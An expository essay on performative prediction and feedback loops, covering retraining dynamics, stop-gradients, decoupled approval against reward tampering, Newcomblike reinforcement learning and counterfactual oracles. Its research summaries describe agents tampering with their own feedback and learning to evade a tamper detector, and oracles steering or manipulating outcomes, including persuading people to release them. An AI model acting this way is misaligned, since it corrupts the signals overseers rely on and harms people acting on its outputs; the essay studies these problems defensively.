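The convergence theorem assumes that a model's influence is small. But on a video platform, the recommendation may affect watch time more than the video itself does. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies this case by assuming that part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the average watch time of a video is s + b·f, where s is the part due to its quality, f is the platform's prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so b is positive.

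Hardt adds regularization, a penalty on large predictions with strength δ. Each round of retraining then gives

new f = (s + b·f)/(1 + δ).

The update multiplies the old prediction by one constant and adds another. It converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Deployment may also change how often each video appears in the data, but this does not affect the result as long as no video disappears and the model can fit each one separately.

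In an example with b = 2, two videos have quality worth 3 and 6 minutes. Without a penalty, predictions for the first video run 3, 9, 21, 45 and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 4, predictions for the two videos settle at 1 and 2 minutes. Viewers watch for 5 and 10 minutes, so the predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly. Designers normally use regularization to help a model generalize to new data, but here it stops the feedback from pushing predictions up indefinitely.

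The penalty changes which model retraining finds. Without it, the only stable predictions would be s/(1 − b), or −3 and −6 minutes, which reverse the ranking and are impossible because watch times can't be negative. The penalized result is clearly better in this example, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularization just to force convergence can eliminate meaningful equilibria.

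For a platform that needs only a ranking, Hardt's alternative is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking then converges to the one based on quality, no matter how strong the positive feedback is, unless the initial predictions are exactly the reverse of the signal.

Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes 44 rounds. The conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video's quality is worth 4 minutes and prominence adds nothing (b = 0), while another's quality is worth 3 minutes and b = 2. With δ = 4, their predictions settle at 0.8 and 1, so the lower-quality video ranks first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences,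 and he notes that the stable predictions then need not be proportional to the signal.

### Two rounds are enough to measure the feedback

Hardt's update rule also lets the service skip most of the retraining. In the two-road model, the service announced 80%, then 50%, then 65%. The first change was −30 points and the second was +15, so the feedback is 15/(−30) = −0.5. The part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast is 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. The service can therefore calculate the stable forecast, 90%/(1 + 0.5) = 60%, without further retraining.

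They are also enough for the service to compute the optimal forecast of 57.5%. Ordinary retraining records therefore sometimes contain enough information to pursue either target. This works only if the response is affine, the service measures outcomes precisely and nothing else changes. If traffic is also growing for other reasons, the ratio of the two changes no longer measures the feedback alone.

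### Language models trained on their own text

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from text that increasingly includes the output of earlier models. Hardt treats this as another case of a stable signal plus feedback. Let P* be the probabilities of the next token in real text, and let a fraction λ of each new training set come from the latest model and the rest from real text. If training fits the data perfectly, the model's distance from P* is multiplied by λ each round. With 90% generated text, the distance halves about every seven rounds. The model still approaches P* if the share of real text falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares that halve every round do not.

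Developers often keep old data instead of replacing it, which slows the correction. If each round adds one part real text to nine parts generated text, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

With no new real text, the model in this theory stays as it is. That prediction is too optimistic, because a real training set is a finite sample. A rare word that is missing by chance from one round's text can drop out of the model, and generated text alone won't bring it back. Hardt cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text degraded models, a problem known as model collapse, and others in which real data prevented it.

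All of this concerns retraining, which takes each training set as given. Minimizing the loss while accounting for the model's effect on its training data would give a different result. Suppose one of two words follows in some context, the more common one 60% of the time in real text, and half of the training data come from the model itself. Retraining converges to 60%. The model with the lowest loss on the data it helps generate would produce the common word about 82% of the time, since repetitive text is easier to predict.

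### Learning and steering

A stable model can keep a bad situation in place. Suppose a bank forecasts that 30% of a group will default, charges a high interest rate, and sees 30% default. Had it forecast 10% and charged less, perhaps only 10% would have defaulted. Both forecasts would then be stable, because the data collected under each would confirm it. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear their own opinions confirmed without learning whether those opinions are reasonable elsewhere.

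An optimal model avoids this trap but introduces another problem. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the loss of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model now in use:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the new model's influence on the data, and reducing it is steering. Moving the coin forecast from 60% to 65% raises the loss on current data by 0.0025, but steering lowers the loss by 0.00375, so the total loss falls by 0.00125.

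A video platform could steer by recommending addictive videos, or by rewarding creators whose output is consistent, which makes their audiences more predictable. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that tests several models on live users and keeps the one with the best results is selecting partly for steering.

How much a firm can gain this way depends on its performative power, which Hardt and colleagues define as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any action available to it. They prove that a model trained only on past data has a loss at most 4L_zP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering people's behavior instead of just learning from past data. A powerful firm may also gain nothing from steering, if none of the changes it can cause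 would improve its forecasts.

Competition can bring the two targets closer together. Suppose C firms forecast the coin, each with an equal share of the influence and each accounting for its own share. In equilibrium they all choose θ = μ/(1 − ε(1 + 1/C)). With the earlier numbers, a monopolist forecasts 65%, two firms forecast 62% and ten firms forecast 60.3%, close to the stable 60%. With more firms, each has less influence, so each can optimize through its own effect on the world and still end up near the solution that ignores such effects. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result and note that colluding firms would return to the monopolist's forecast.

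They also find that personalized decisions increase a firm's power and that good alternatives for its users reduce it. In practice, they suggest measuring how much consumption changes when a platform swaps its top two items, which gives a lower bound on the firm's power.

Steering can benefit people, as when a school helps students graduate. But both solutions minimize a prediction loss, which may have little to do with anyone's welfare. Under squared error, a student who is certain to drop out is as good as one who is certain to graduate, since both are perfectly predictable. A school that pursued the optimal model for this loss could lower it by giving up on students whose prospects are uncertain. If the loss counted dropouts instead, the optimal model would be the one whose forecasts led to the most effective help. A school that only retrained would have no reason to look for that model.

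Even a sensible loss can shift burdens onto the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2021 result by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues about institutions, such as lenders, that assume everyone games their rules perfectly. Within a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, this is the one whose optimal rule has the highest "social burden", a measure of how heavily a decision rule burdens the people it judges.

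## How the gradient is computed decides the target

Programmers rarely choose directly between the stable and the optimal model. How their code computes each update usually determines which one they get, so two procedures can use the same loss on the same coin and still end at different forecasts.

### Two ways to differentiate an average loss

For the coin from the previous section, with x held at +1, a forecast p makes the chance of heads f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. The stable forecast is 60% and the optimal one is 65%.

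Suppose the current forecast for heads is p = 0.6. If the coin lands heads, the squared error is (1 − p)², which has a slope of −0.8 at p = 0.6. If it lands tails, the squared error is p², which has a slope of 1.2. Heads comes up 60% of the time, so the average slope is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0. A procedure that averages these slopes leaves the forecast at 60%.

One can also average the losses first and then work out how the average changes with p. Raising the forecast by one point raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point, and at a forecast of 60% the loss is 0.36 on tails and 0.16 on heads. The indirect term, (1 − 2 × 0.60) × 0.25, is therefore 0.25 × (0.16 − 0.36) = −0.05. The direct term is still 0, so a procedure that includes both terms raises the forecast until it reaches 65%, where the two terms cancel.

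The two calculations differ only in the order of operations. With y for the outcome of the toss, they are:

- inside: average over y ~ f(p) of [d/dp loss(p, y)]
- outside: d/dp of [average over y ~ f(p) of loss(p, y)]

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) write the inside version as the slope of loss(p, ⊥f(p)). The stop-gradient operator, ⊥, passes a value through unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. No ordinary mathematical function does both, because a function that returns its input has a slope of 1 rather than 0. The operator is a notational convention that mirrors commands in the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch.

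Ordinary supervised learning has an implicit stop-gradient. The result of a toss enters the program as a 0 or a 1, with no record of how the forecast affected the odds, so the software computes only the direct term of the gradient.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds well beyond squared error. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards the true probability most, as long as the forecast can't change that probability. For any smooth rule of this kind, the stop-gradient slope is the gap f(p) − p multiplied by the curvature of the rule. If the curvature is positive, the slope is zero only at a fixed point, a forecast that equals the true probability once someone has made it. The full gradient isn't guaranteed to stop at a fixed point, and where it stops depends on the rule. Replacing squared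 error with a logarithmic score moves the optimal coin forecast from 65% to about 64.6%, while the stable forecast stays at 60%.

### Procedures that seek the stable forecast

Repeated risk minimization is the full retraining described earlier. With a strictly proper score, each round replaces p with f(p), and the forecasts converge from any starting point if the slope of f is always between −1 and 1.

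Online learning takes one small step after each toss. From a forecast of 60%, with a learning rate of α, heads moves the forecast up by 0.8α and tails moves it down by 1.2α. These moves cancel out on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved convergence for noisy steps like these in the general setting. Training on batches of outcomes has the same target. So does training on the average of all past losses, if it converges.

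Small gradient steps can converge to a fixed point even when full retraining moves away from it. Suppose that near the fixed point, raising the forecast by 1 percentage point lowers the true probability by 1.5 points. Each round of full retraining overshoots, leaving the forecast on the other side of the fixed point and 1.5 times as far away. A step along the average gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 halves the distance. With two outcomes, small enough steps converge from nearby whenever the slope of f at the fixed point is below 1, however negative it is. With more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence under a stricter condition that limits the size of the forecast's influence in every direction.

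When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula f, which gives the probability of a run for each forecast, has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. At 60% the slope of f is 1.225, so small deviations from it grow. Training therefore drifts down to 10% if it starts at 55%, and up to 90% if it starts at 65%. A learner that tried every forecast and kept the one with the lowest squared error would instead forecast a run with 100% probability, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

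No-regret learning can have either target, depending on how one defines regret. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with a rival forecaster that knows the learner's announced forecast, and therefore the true odds, but not how the coin will land. Both are scored on the same tosses, so the rival's best forecast is f(p). If f and the scores are continuous and the scores don't vary too wildly, the learner's average regret falls to zero exactly when its average forecasting error does. The forecasts could still keep moving among several fixed points, but if they converge, the limit is a fixed point.

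This test is stricter than Farina and Perdomo's, which compares the learner with a single fixed model. The learner in the earlier example, whose forecasts converged to one-half, passes their test, but a rival given each forecast would predict every outcome correctly.

Other comparisons lead to the optimal forecast instead. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) score each rival on the outcomes that its own forecast would have produced. By this measure, a learner that stays at 60% keeps accumulating regret. Comparing the learner with a rival that predicts every toss perfectly has the same effect, because the rival's loss is always zero and minimizing regret then means minimizing the learner's own loss.

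### Procedures that seek the optimal forecast

A policy-gradient method draws a forecast from an adjustable distribution, announces it, and makes that forecast more likely if the loss is lower than usual. Suppose it announces 55% half the time and 65% the other half. The average loss is 0.24375 after the first forecast and 0.23875 after the second, so training shifts toward 65%. Because each loss already reflects the forecast's effect on the coin, the method accounts for that effect without modeling it.

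Learning a value for each forecast works the same way. The learner keeps a separate running average of the loss for each forecast (55%, 60%, 65% and so on) and ends up choosing 65%.

Either method could take a long time to tell 65% from 60% on this coin, because the average losses differ by only 0.00125 and the loss varies by far more from toss to toss. A learner needs about 20,000 tosses at each forecast before the standard error of the difference is as small as the difference, so a short training run might not show which target it had.

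Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing term directly with a method called performative gradient descent. The method first takes a few ordinary gradient steps and records a summary of the data, such as the average, after each deployment. Comparing these summaries shows how the data respond to the parameters, much as two rounds of retraining were enough to measure the feedback in the two-road model. The method then uses this response to compute the indirect term and adds it to the direct term.

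To do this, the designer has to know the general form of the data distribution, such as a bell curve with an unknown average. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as there are parameters, which rules out direct use on a large neural network. If the steps are too small, noise swamps the measured response, and if they are too large, a curved response looks straight. For a model with one parameter, Izzo and colleagues prove that the method converges to a point where the full gradient is close to zero. Their proof assumes that the loss is convex once the model's influence is included.

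Performative gradient descent was tested on simulated data. In a pricing task with five goods, demand fell as prices rose. Full retraining treated demand as fixed, which makes a higher price always appear to bring in more revenue, so it set every price to the maximum and left it there. Performative gradient descent found the prices with the highest revenue. In a spam-filtering task where spammers adapted to the filter, its loss was about 9% lower than that of ordinary gradient steps, and in a regression task its loss was less than a tenth of theirs. The advantage depends on how far apart the two targets are, and the regression task was designed to make that gap large.

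The method assumes that the population reacts immediately. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends it to populations that take time to adapt, where the data depend on the population's earlier state as well as on the current model.

The table collects these procedures for a coin that responds to each announcement.

| Procedure | Target | Coin forecast | Main conditions for reaching it |
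|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated risk minimization | Stable | 60% | Slope of f between −1 and 1 |
| Online gradient steps on observed outcomes | Stable | 60% | Slope of f below 1 at the fixed point; small, shrinking steps |
| No-regret learning judged on realized outcomes | Accurate on average; stable if it converges | 60% | Continuous f and scores; scores of limited variance |
| Policy gradients over sampled forecasts | Optimal | 65% | Enough exploration; no inferior local optimum |
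| A learned value for each forecast | Optimal | 65% | Repeated trials of every forecast |
| Estimated performative gradient | Optimal | 65% | Known form of the data; convex loss |

The targets in the table are those of the update rule alone. An outer loop that selects among learners by total score can restore the term that a stop-gradient removes.

### Decoupled approval

Reinforcement learning usually relies on sampled actions and numerical feedback, so a programmer can't simply differentiate the score and leave out the environment's response. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gets the effect of a stop-gradient in another way, for agents whose actions can corrupt the feedback they learn from.

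In their setup, a supervisor rates how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. The agent therefore only has to maximize the immediate rating. Each training step has four parts:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π.
2. It independently draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, while the supervisor rates k.
4. The update makes k more or less likely according to the observed rating, changing the parameters by α · rating · ∇ log π(k | s).

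In an ordinary approval method, the supervisor rates the same action the agent executes. Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but, when executed, adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. Working then earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training reinforces tampering. If the executed and rated actions are instead drawn separately from a policy that tampers half the time, the bonus averages 5 whichever action the supervisor rates. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training reinforces working.

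Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption. The corruption still happens, but the update doesn't credit any action for it. The same approach would work for the coin if the forecaster announced one sampled forecast and used the toss to score another, independently sampled one. A policy-gradient method would then train the forecaster toward 60% instead of 65%.

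The guarantee fails if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering. In the example, if the policy tampered half the time, tampering would then get an average rating of 5, while working would get 1. If the policy tampered less than 10% of the time, the average bonus would be below 1 and training would still favor working. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something similar holds more generally when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the question open.

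The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples and then unlock a door to a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
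|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. An agent that maximizes only its immediate rating has no reason to go looking for the blocks, though it may still use them if they are in its path. With policy gradients, decoupling then cut the remaining tampering from 18% to 6%. This matches the rate for the agent whose feedback was out of reach, which presumably disturbed the blocks by accident. Using a learned detector to penalize tampering did not help, because the agent learned to get around the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

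For most agents, the results are averages over only two training runs. The ratings came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human supervisors, who make mistakes. People may also find it harder to judge an action that the agent never carries out.

The Q-learning version also needs a correction for how often the agent queries each action. Uesato and colleagues found cases where leaving it out made the agent converge to tampering, even though the feedback was the same. In REALab, removing the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

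### When the world responds to the policy itself

So far, the coin has responded to each announcement, but other environments respond to what an agent is known to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may work better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, some drivers start to cut them off.

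Bell and colleagues model this with rewards and transitions that depend on the whole policy as well as the action. They name the model after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. In their version, a transparent box holds 5, and an agent may take an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put 10 in the opaque box with probability x, the probability that the agent takes only that box.

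Taking the opaque box alone yields 10x on average, and taking both yields 5 more at any fixed x. But the policy as a whole averages 5 + 5x, so the best policy always takes only the opaque box and gets 10. A learner that estimates the value of each action does not keep to this policy. When it occasionally tries both boxes, it gets 15, so it starts to take both more often. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner ends up with 5. By then, taking only the opaque box yields nothing, so exploring does not lead the learner back.

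Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. This is the counterpart of a stable model. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges, its final policy is ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting, provided its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates. In environments that respond continuously to the policy, Q-learning and Sarsa estimates become accurate if the agent keeps exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

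A ratifiable policy is not always the best one. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of itself, and each player gets a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable because a player who switched to A alone would get nothing, but it gives each player half the reward of both always choosing A.

This coin differs from the earlier one in how it responds when the learner tries a new forecast. If a coin responds to each announcement, trying 65% changes the odds on that toss, and the learner finds that its average loss falls. If the coin responds instead to the service's usual forecast, and that forecast is 60%, a single announcement of 65% leaves the chance of heads at 60% and raises the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.2425, so the learner stays at 60%. The same algorithm, with the same loss function, now settles on the stable forecast instead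 of the optimal one.

Newcomb's problem changes in the same way if the predictor foresees each action instead of the policy. With perfect foresight, taking one box always yields 10 and taking both always yields 5, so a value-based learner takes one box. Versions like this fit an ordinary Markov decision process.

Policy gradients can still have this problem, even though they adjust a policy. In the version where the predictor knows only the policy, the standard update compares the two actions at the current x and gets 10x − (10x + 5) = −5, so it lowers x. The full slope of 5 + 5x is +5 because it includes the effect of x on the contents of the box, an indirect term of +10 that the update leaves out.

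A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that every environment of this kind that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy. But learners can fail to converge to it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities to avoid an opponent who can predict its policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A common type of learner can't converge to this even mixture because it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value and explores less and less. In another of their examples, even a learner that mixes its actions more smoothly never settles.

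*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly rather than only learning action values. That requires comparing policies after the world has had time to respond to each one, which may be slow and expensive for something like a fleet of cars. Bell and colleagues are more optimistic about adapting existing methods. They expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, and note that some value-based learners find the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy.

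## Forecasts that influence what they predict

A learner can find out by trial and error how the world responds to its forecasts. A more capable forecaster could predict the response and choose its forecast accordingly. This matters for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. Some safety researchers have proposed oracles as an alternative to AI systems that act on their own, because an oracle can affect the world only through its answers. But people act on those answers, so an oracle trained for accuracy may score better if its answers make events easier to forecast.

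### How to score a probability

A scoring rule rates a forecast once the outcome is known. Two common rules, written here as losses for a forecast p that an event will happen, are:

- quadratic: (1 − p)² if the event happens, p² if it doesn't
- logarithmic: −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A forecast of 90% has a quadratic loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 2.30. Language models minimize the logarithmic loss when they learn to predict text.

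Both rules are strictly proper, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss as long as it can't change the true probability q. But, as in the two-road model, the loss also depends on how predictable the outcome is. For an honest forecast, the expected quadratic loss is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. If an oracle's answers change q, the rule rewards the oracle both for matching q and for pushing q toward 0 or 1.

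### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

As before, f(p) is the true probability once the oracle has announced p, and a fixed point is a forecast with f(p) = p. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, however many outcomes there are. There is exactly one if the true probabilities that follow any two forecasts differ by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the difference between the forecasts. When people react more strongly than that, there may be several.

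Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 98% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They rush whenever a trusted oracle puts the chance of failure at 50% or more. Forecasts of 10% and 98% would then both be accurate. The expected quadratic loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second. The expected logarithmic losses are 0.33 and 0.10. Under both rules, the oracle scores best by forecasting 98%, which sets off the rush and makes the bank likely to fail.

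This holds for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike. The expected loss of any given forecast, plotted against the true probability, is a straight line. An honest forecast has the lowest expected loss at each probability, so an honest forecaster's loss follows the lower edge of these lines, which is a concave curve. If the rule is symmetric, the curve peaks at 50% and falls on both sides, so a fixed point farther from 50% always has a lower expected loss. Even without symmetry, the curve over any interval is lowest at one of the ends, so a fixed point between two others never has the lowest expected loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the equivalent for any number of outcomes.

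A designer can change which fixed point scores highest by adding a bonus whenever the bank survives. The rule stays strictly proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. In this example, any bonus above 0.08 makes the 10% forecast score higher. But the designer then has to specify which outcomes are good, and oracles were supposed to make that unnecessary. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) remark in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that rewarding a predictor for desirable outcomes essentially means building an agent.

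People can refuse to go along with a forecast that would lead to a bad outcome, which gives some protection when a single person decides. This gives little protection in a bank run, where each customer who believes the forecast is better off withdrawing, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about a forecast that share prices will fall. They also note that requiring only that forecasts *look* good to their readers is a weak safeguard when the consequences are far off and hard to understand.

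### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

So far the oracle has at least been accurate. In the two-road and coin examples, however, the best-scoring forecast missed the only fixed point.

A comparison with a trader explains why. Suppose a trader can buy securities at many different prices, each paying $1 if the bank fails. A trader who thinks failure is 60% likely buys everything priced up to 60 cents, so the highest price paid reveals the trader's belief. But if buying one more at 61 cents made failure slightly more likely, it would also raise the value of the securities the trader already owns. That gain could make the small loss on the extra purchase worth taking, and the highest price paid would then overstate the trader's belief.

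Forecasters under a proper scoring rule have the same kind of stake. Let g(p) be the loss if the event doesn't happen minus the loss if it does. For the quadratic rule, g(p) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which is zero at 50% and grows as the forecast becomes more confident. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the error of the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%:

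p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

Here f′ is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, and g′ is how fast the stake grows. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the forecaster has no stake. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this would be a coincidence. If one draws a smooth f at random from any reasonably spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

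They also prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. If the true probability always equals the forecast, then for any p* strictly between 0 and 1, some more extreme forecast scores strictly better than p*. If the world then changes slightly, so that each forecast other than p* produces a true probability a little closer to p* than the forecast itself, p* becomes the only fixed point. The scores barely change, so the more extreme forecast still scores better than p*, although it is no longer accurate.

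The formula also limits the error. For the quadratic rule, g/g′ is p − 1/2, so the error is at most half the slope of f. Suppose a coin has its only fixed point at 83.3%, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, but the true chance is then 87.5%, so the error is 12.5 points, the largest the bound allows. The logarithmic rule produces a smaller error because its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. Under that rule, the best-scoring forecast for this coin is about 90%, with a true chance of 85%, and the error can never exceed about 0.22 times the slope.

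With more outcomes, the errors remain substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear responses for five outcomes and found the best quadratic-score forecast in 948 cases. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, it was above 0.138. Errors were larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the outcomes, and this distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence. Real responses may not resemble these random ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the errors.

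### Changing the score

For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If the stake is g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K, and a large K keeps the best forecast close to the truth. Limiting the error to one percentage point when the slope is a quarter requires K = 25. But the penalties then become very uneven. The same small misreport is penalized about 270,000 times as heavily when the truth is near 75% as when it is near 25%, so a model trained this way would have almost no reason to be accurate about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential rule would also favor the bank run, since it always rewards a higher fixed point over a lower one.

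Penalizing dishonesty directly is another option. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit, whose expected cost grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and p₀, the probability before anyone announced anything. The true probability drifts toward the forecast by a fraction α of the gap. Under the quadratic rule, with an expected audit cost of k(p − p₀)² and k large enough, the best forecast is

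p = p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(2k + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. For the coin whose stable and optimal forecasts were 60% and 65%, an audit with k = 2 brings the best forecast down to 61%. Only an infinite penalty would bring it to exactly 60%. The error again goes the other way when forecasts tend to defeat themselves, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win.

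Chan finds that a flat fee combined with audits removes the problem, because the forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the penalty. This may suit a human expert on a salary. It is much less useful for training an oracle, since the auditor has to know the right answer to measure how far off the forecast is, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

### A forecaster trained only on the past

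One objection is that developers mostly train models on records of past events. A model's output can't change an old share price, so training on such records doesn't reward influence. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't reward it even when outcomes react to predictions, because an implicit stop-gradient treats each outcome as fixed.

The objection is right about the training signal but doesn't settle what the model learns. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that two different policies fit historical data equally well. One reports its honest probability estimates, and the other reports whatever gets the best expected score. On historical data these are the same number, because a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. They can differ once people start reading the forecasts. Suppose announcing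 either an 80% or a 30% chance of some event would make the announcement true. The score maximizer chooses 80%, because its expected quadratic loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. The honest predictor has no reason to prefer either, so which one it reports depends on something else about how it works.

Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument about language models. The training data contain no case in which the model's forecast would have been better or worse if it had accounted for its own influence. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes accounting for it, and whether the model does so depends on how it generalizes. The data do include many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts affect events, so a model can learn how such influence works without ever having had any.

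There is some reason to expect training to produce an honest policy. An honest policy and a score-maximizing policy both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer also has to compute which report would score best, and this extra computation doesn't improve its score in training. Hudson and Treutlein argue that if training tends to find simpler solutions, it should find the honest policy.

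The argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about simplicity, and no experiment in the essay tests it. Influence can also arise in other ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that a model may search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, and that models may be selected by their results, for example through economic competition.

A model might also aim for either the best expected score when it answers or the best score once the question is settled. These aims are again identical on historical data, but a model with the second aim would have a reason to make its old forecast come true if it later got a chance to affect the outcome.

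The same reasoning applies to language models that learn forecasting from questions that have already closed. A developer can show the model a question with only the news available at the time, ask for a probability and score it against the recorded answer. The forecast cannot change that answer, so steering earns no reward under any training algorithm, even a policy-gradient method, which would find the steering forecast for a coin that reacts. However, closed questions leave open which of the two policies the model has learned.

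Training on live questions would be different if a developer published the model's forecasts, waited for the answers and then reinforced the forecasts that scored well, because each score would include the effect of publication on the outcome. That effect would be negligible for a forecast that few people read, but if a forecast could move a market, training would favor forecasts that move it somewhere predictable.

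### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the influence from the score itself. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure", and nobody ever sees the answer.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
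4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer can't have affected anyone, so its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this setup for the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and some possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. Such an answer brings the oracle no reward, because people read it only after the episode is over.

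An experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 thus earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that no one saw, but not on forecasts that people saw. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

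The usefulness of such answers depends on the question. In the two-road model, a counterfactual oracle would announce 80%, the figure for traffic without a forecast, and drivers' reactions would then bring the actual figure to 50%. Such a forecast is bad for choosing a route but good as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts.

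The method also requires many questions, about 100,000 to collect a thousand training examples if one answer in a hundred is erased. Someone then has to find out the truth in the erased cases. An oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment works learns nothing unless somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Users then don't have to go without answers, but the oracle's honesty depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads its answers.

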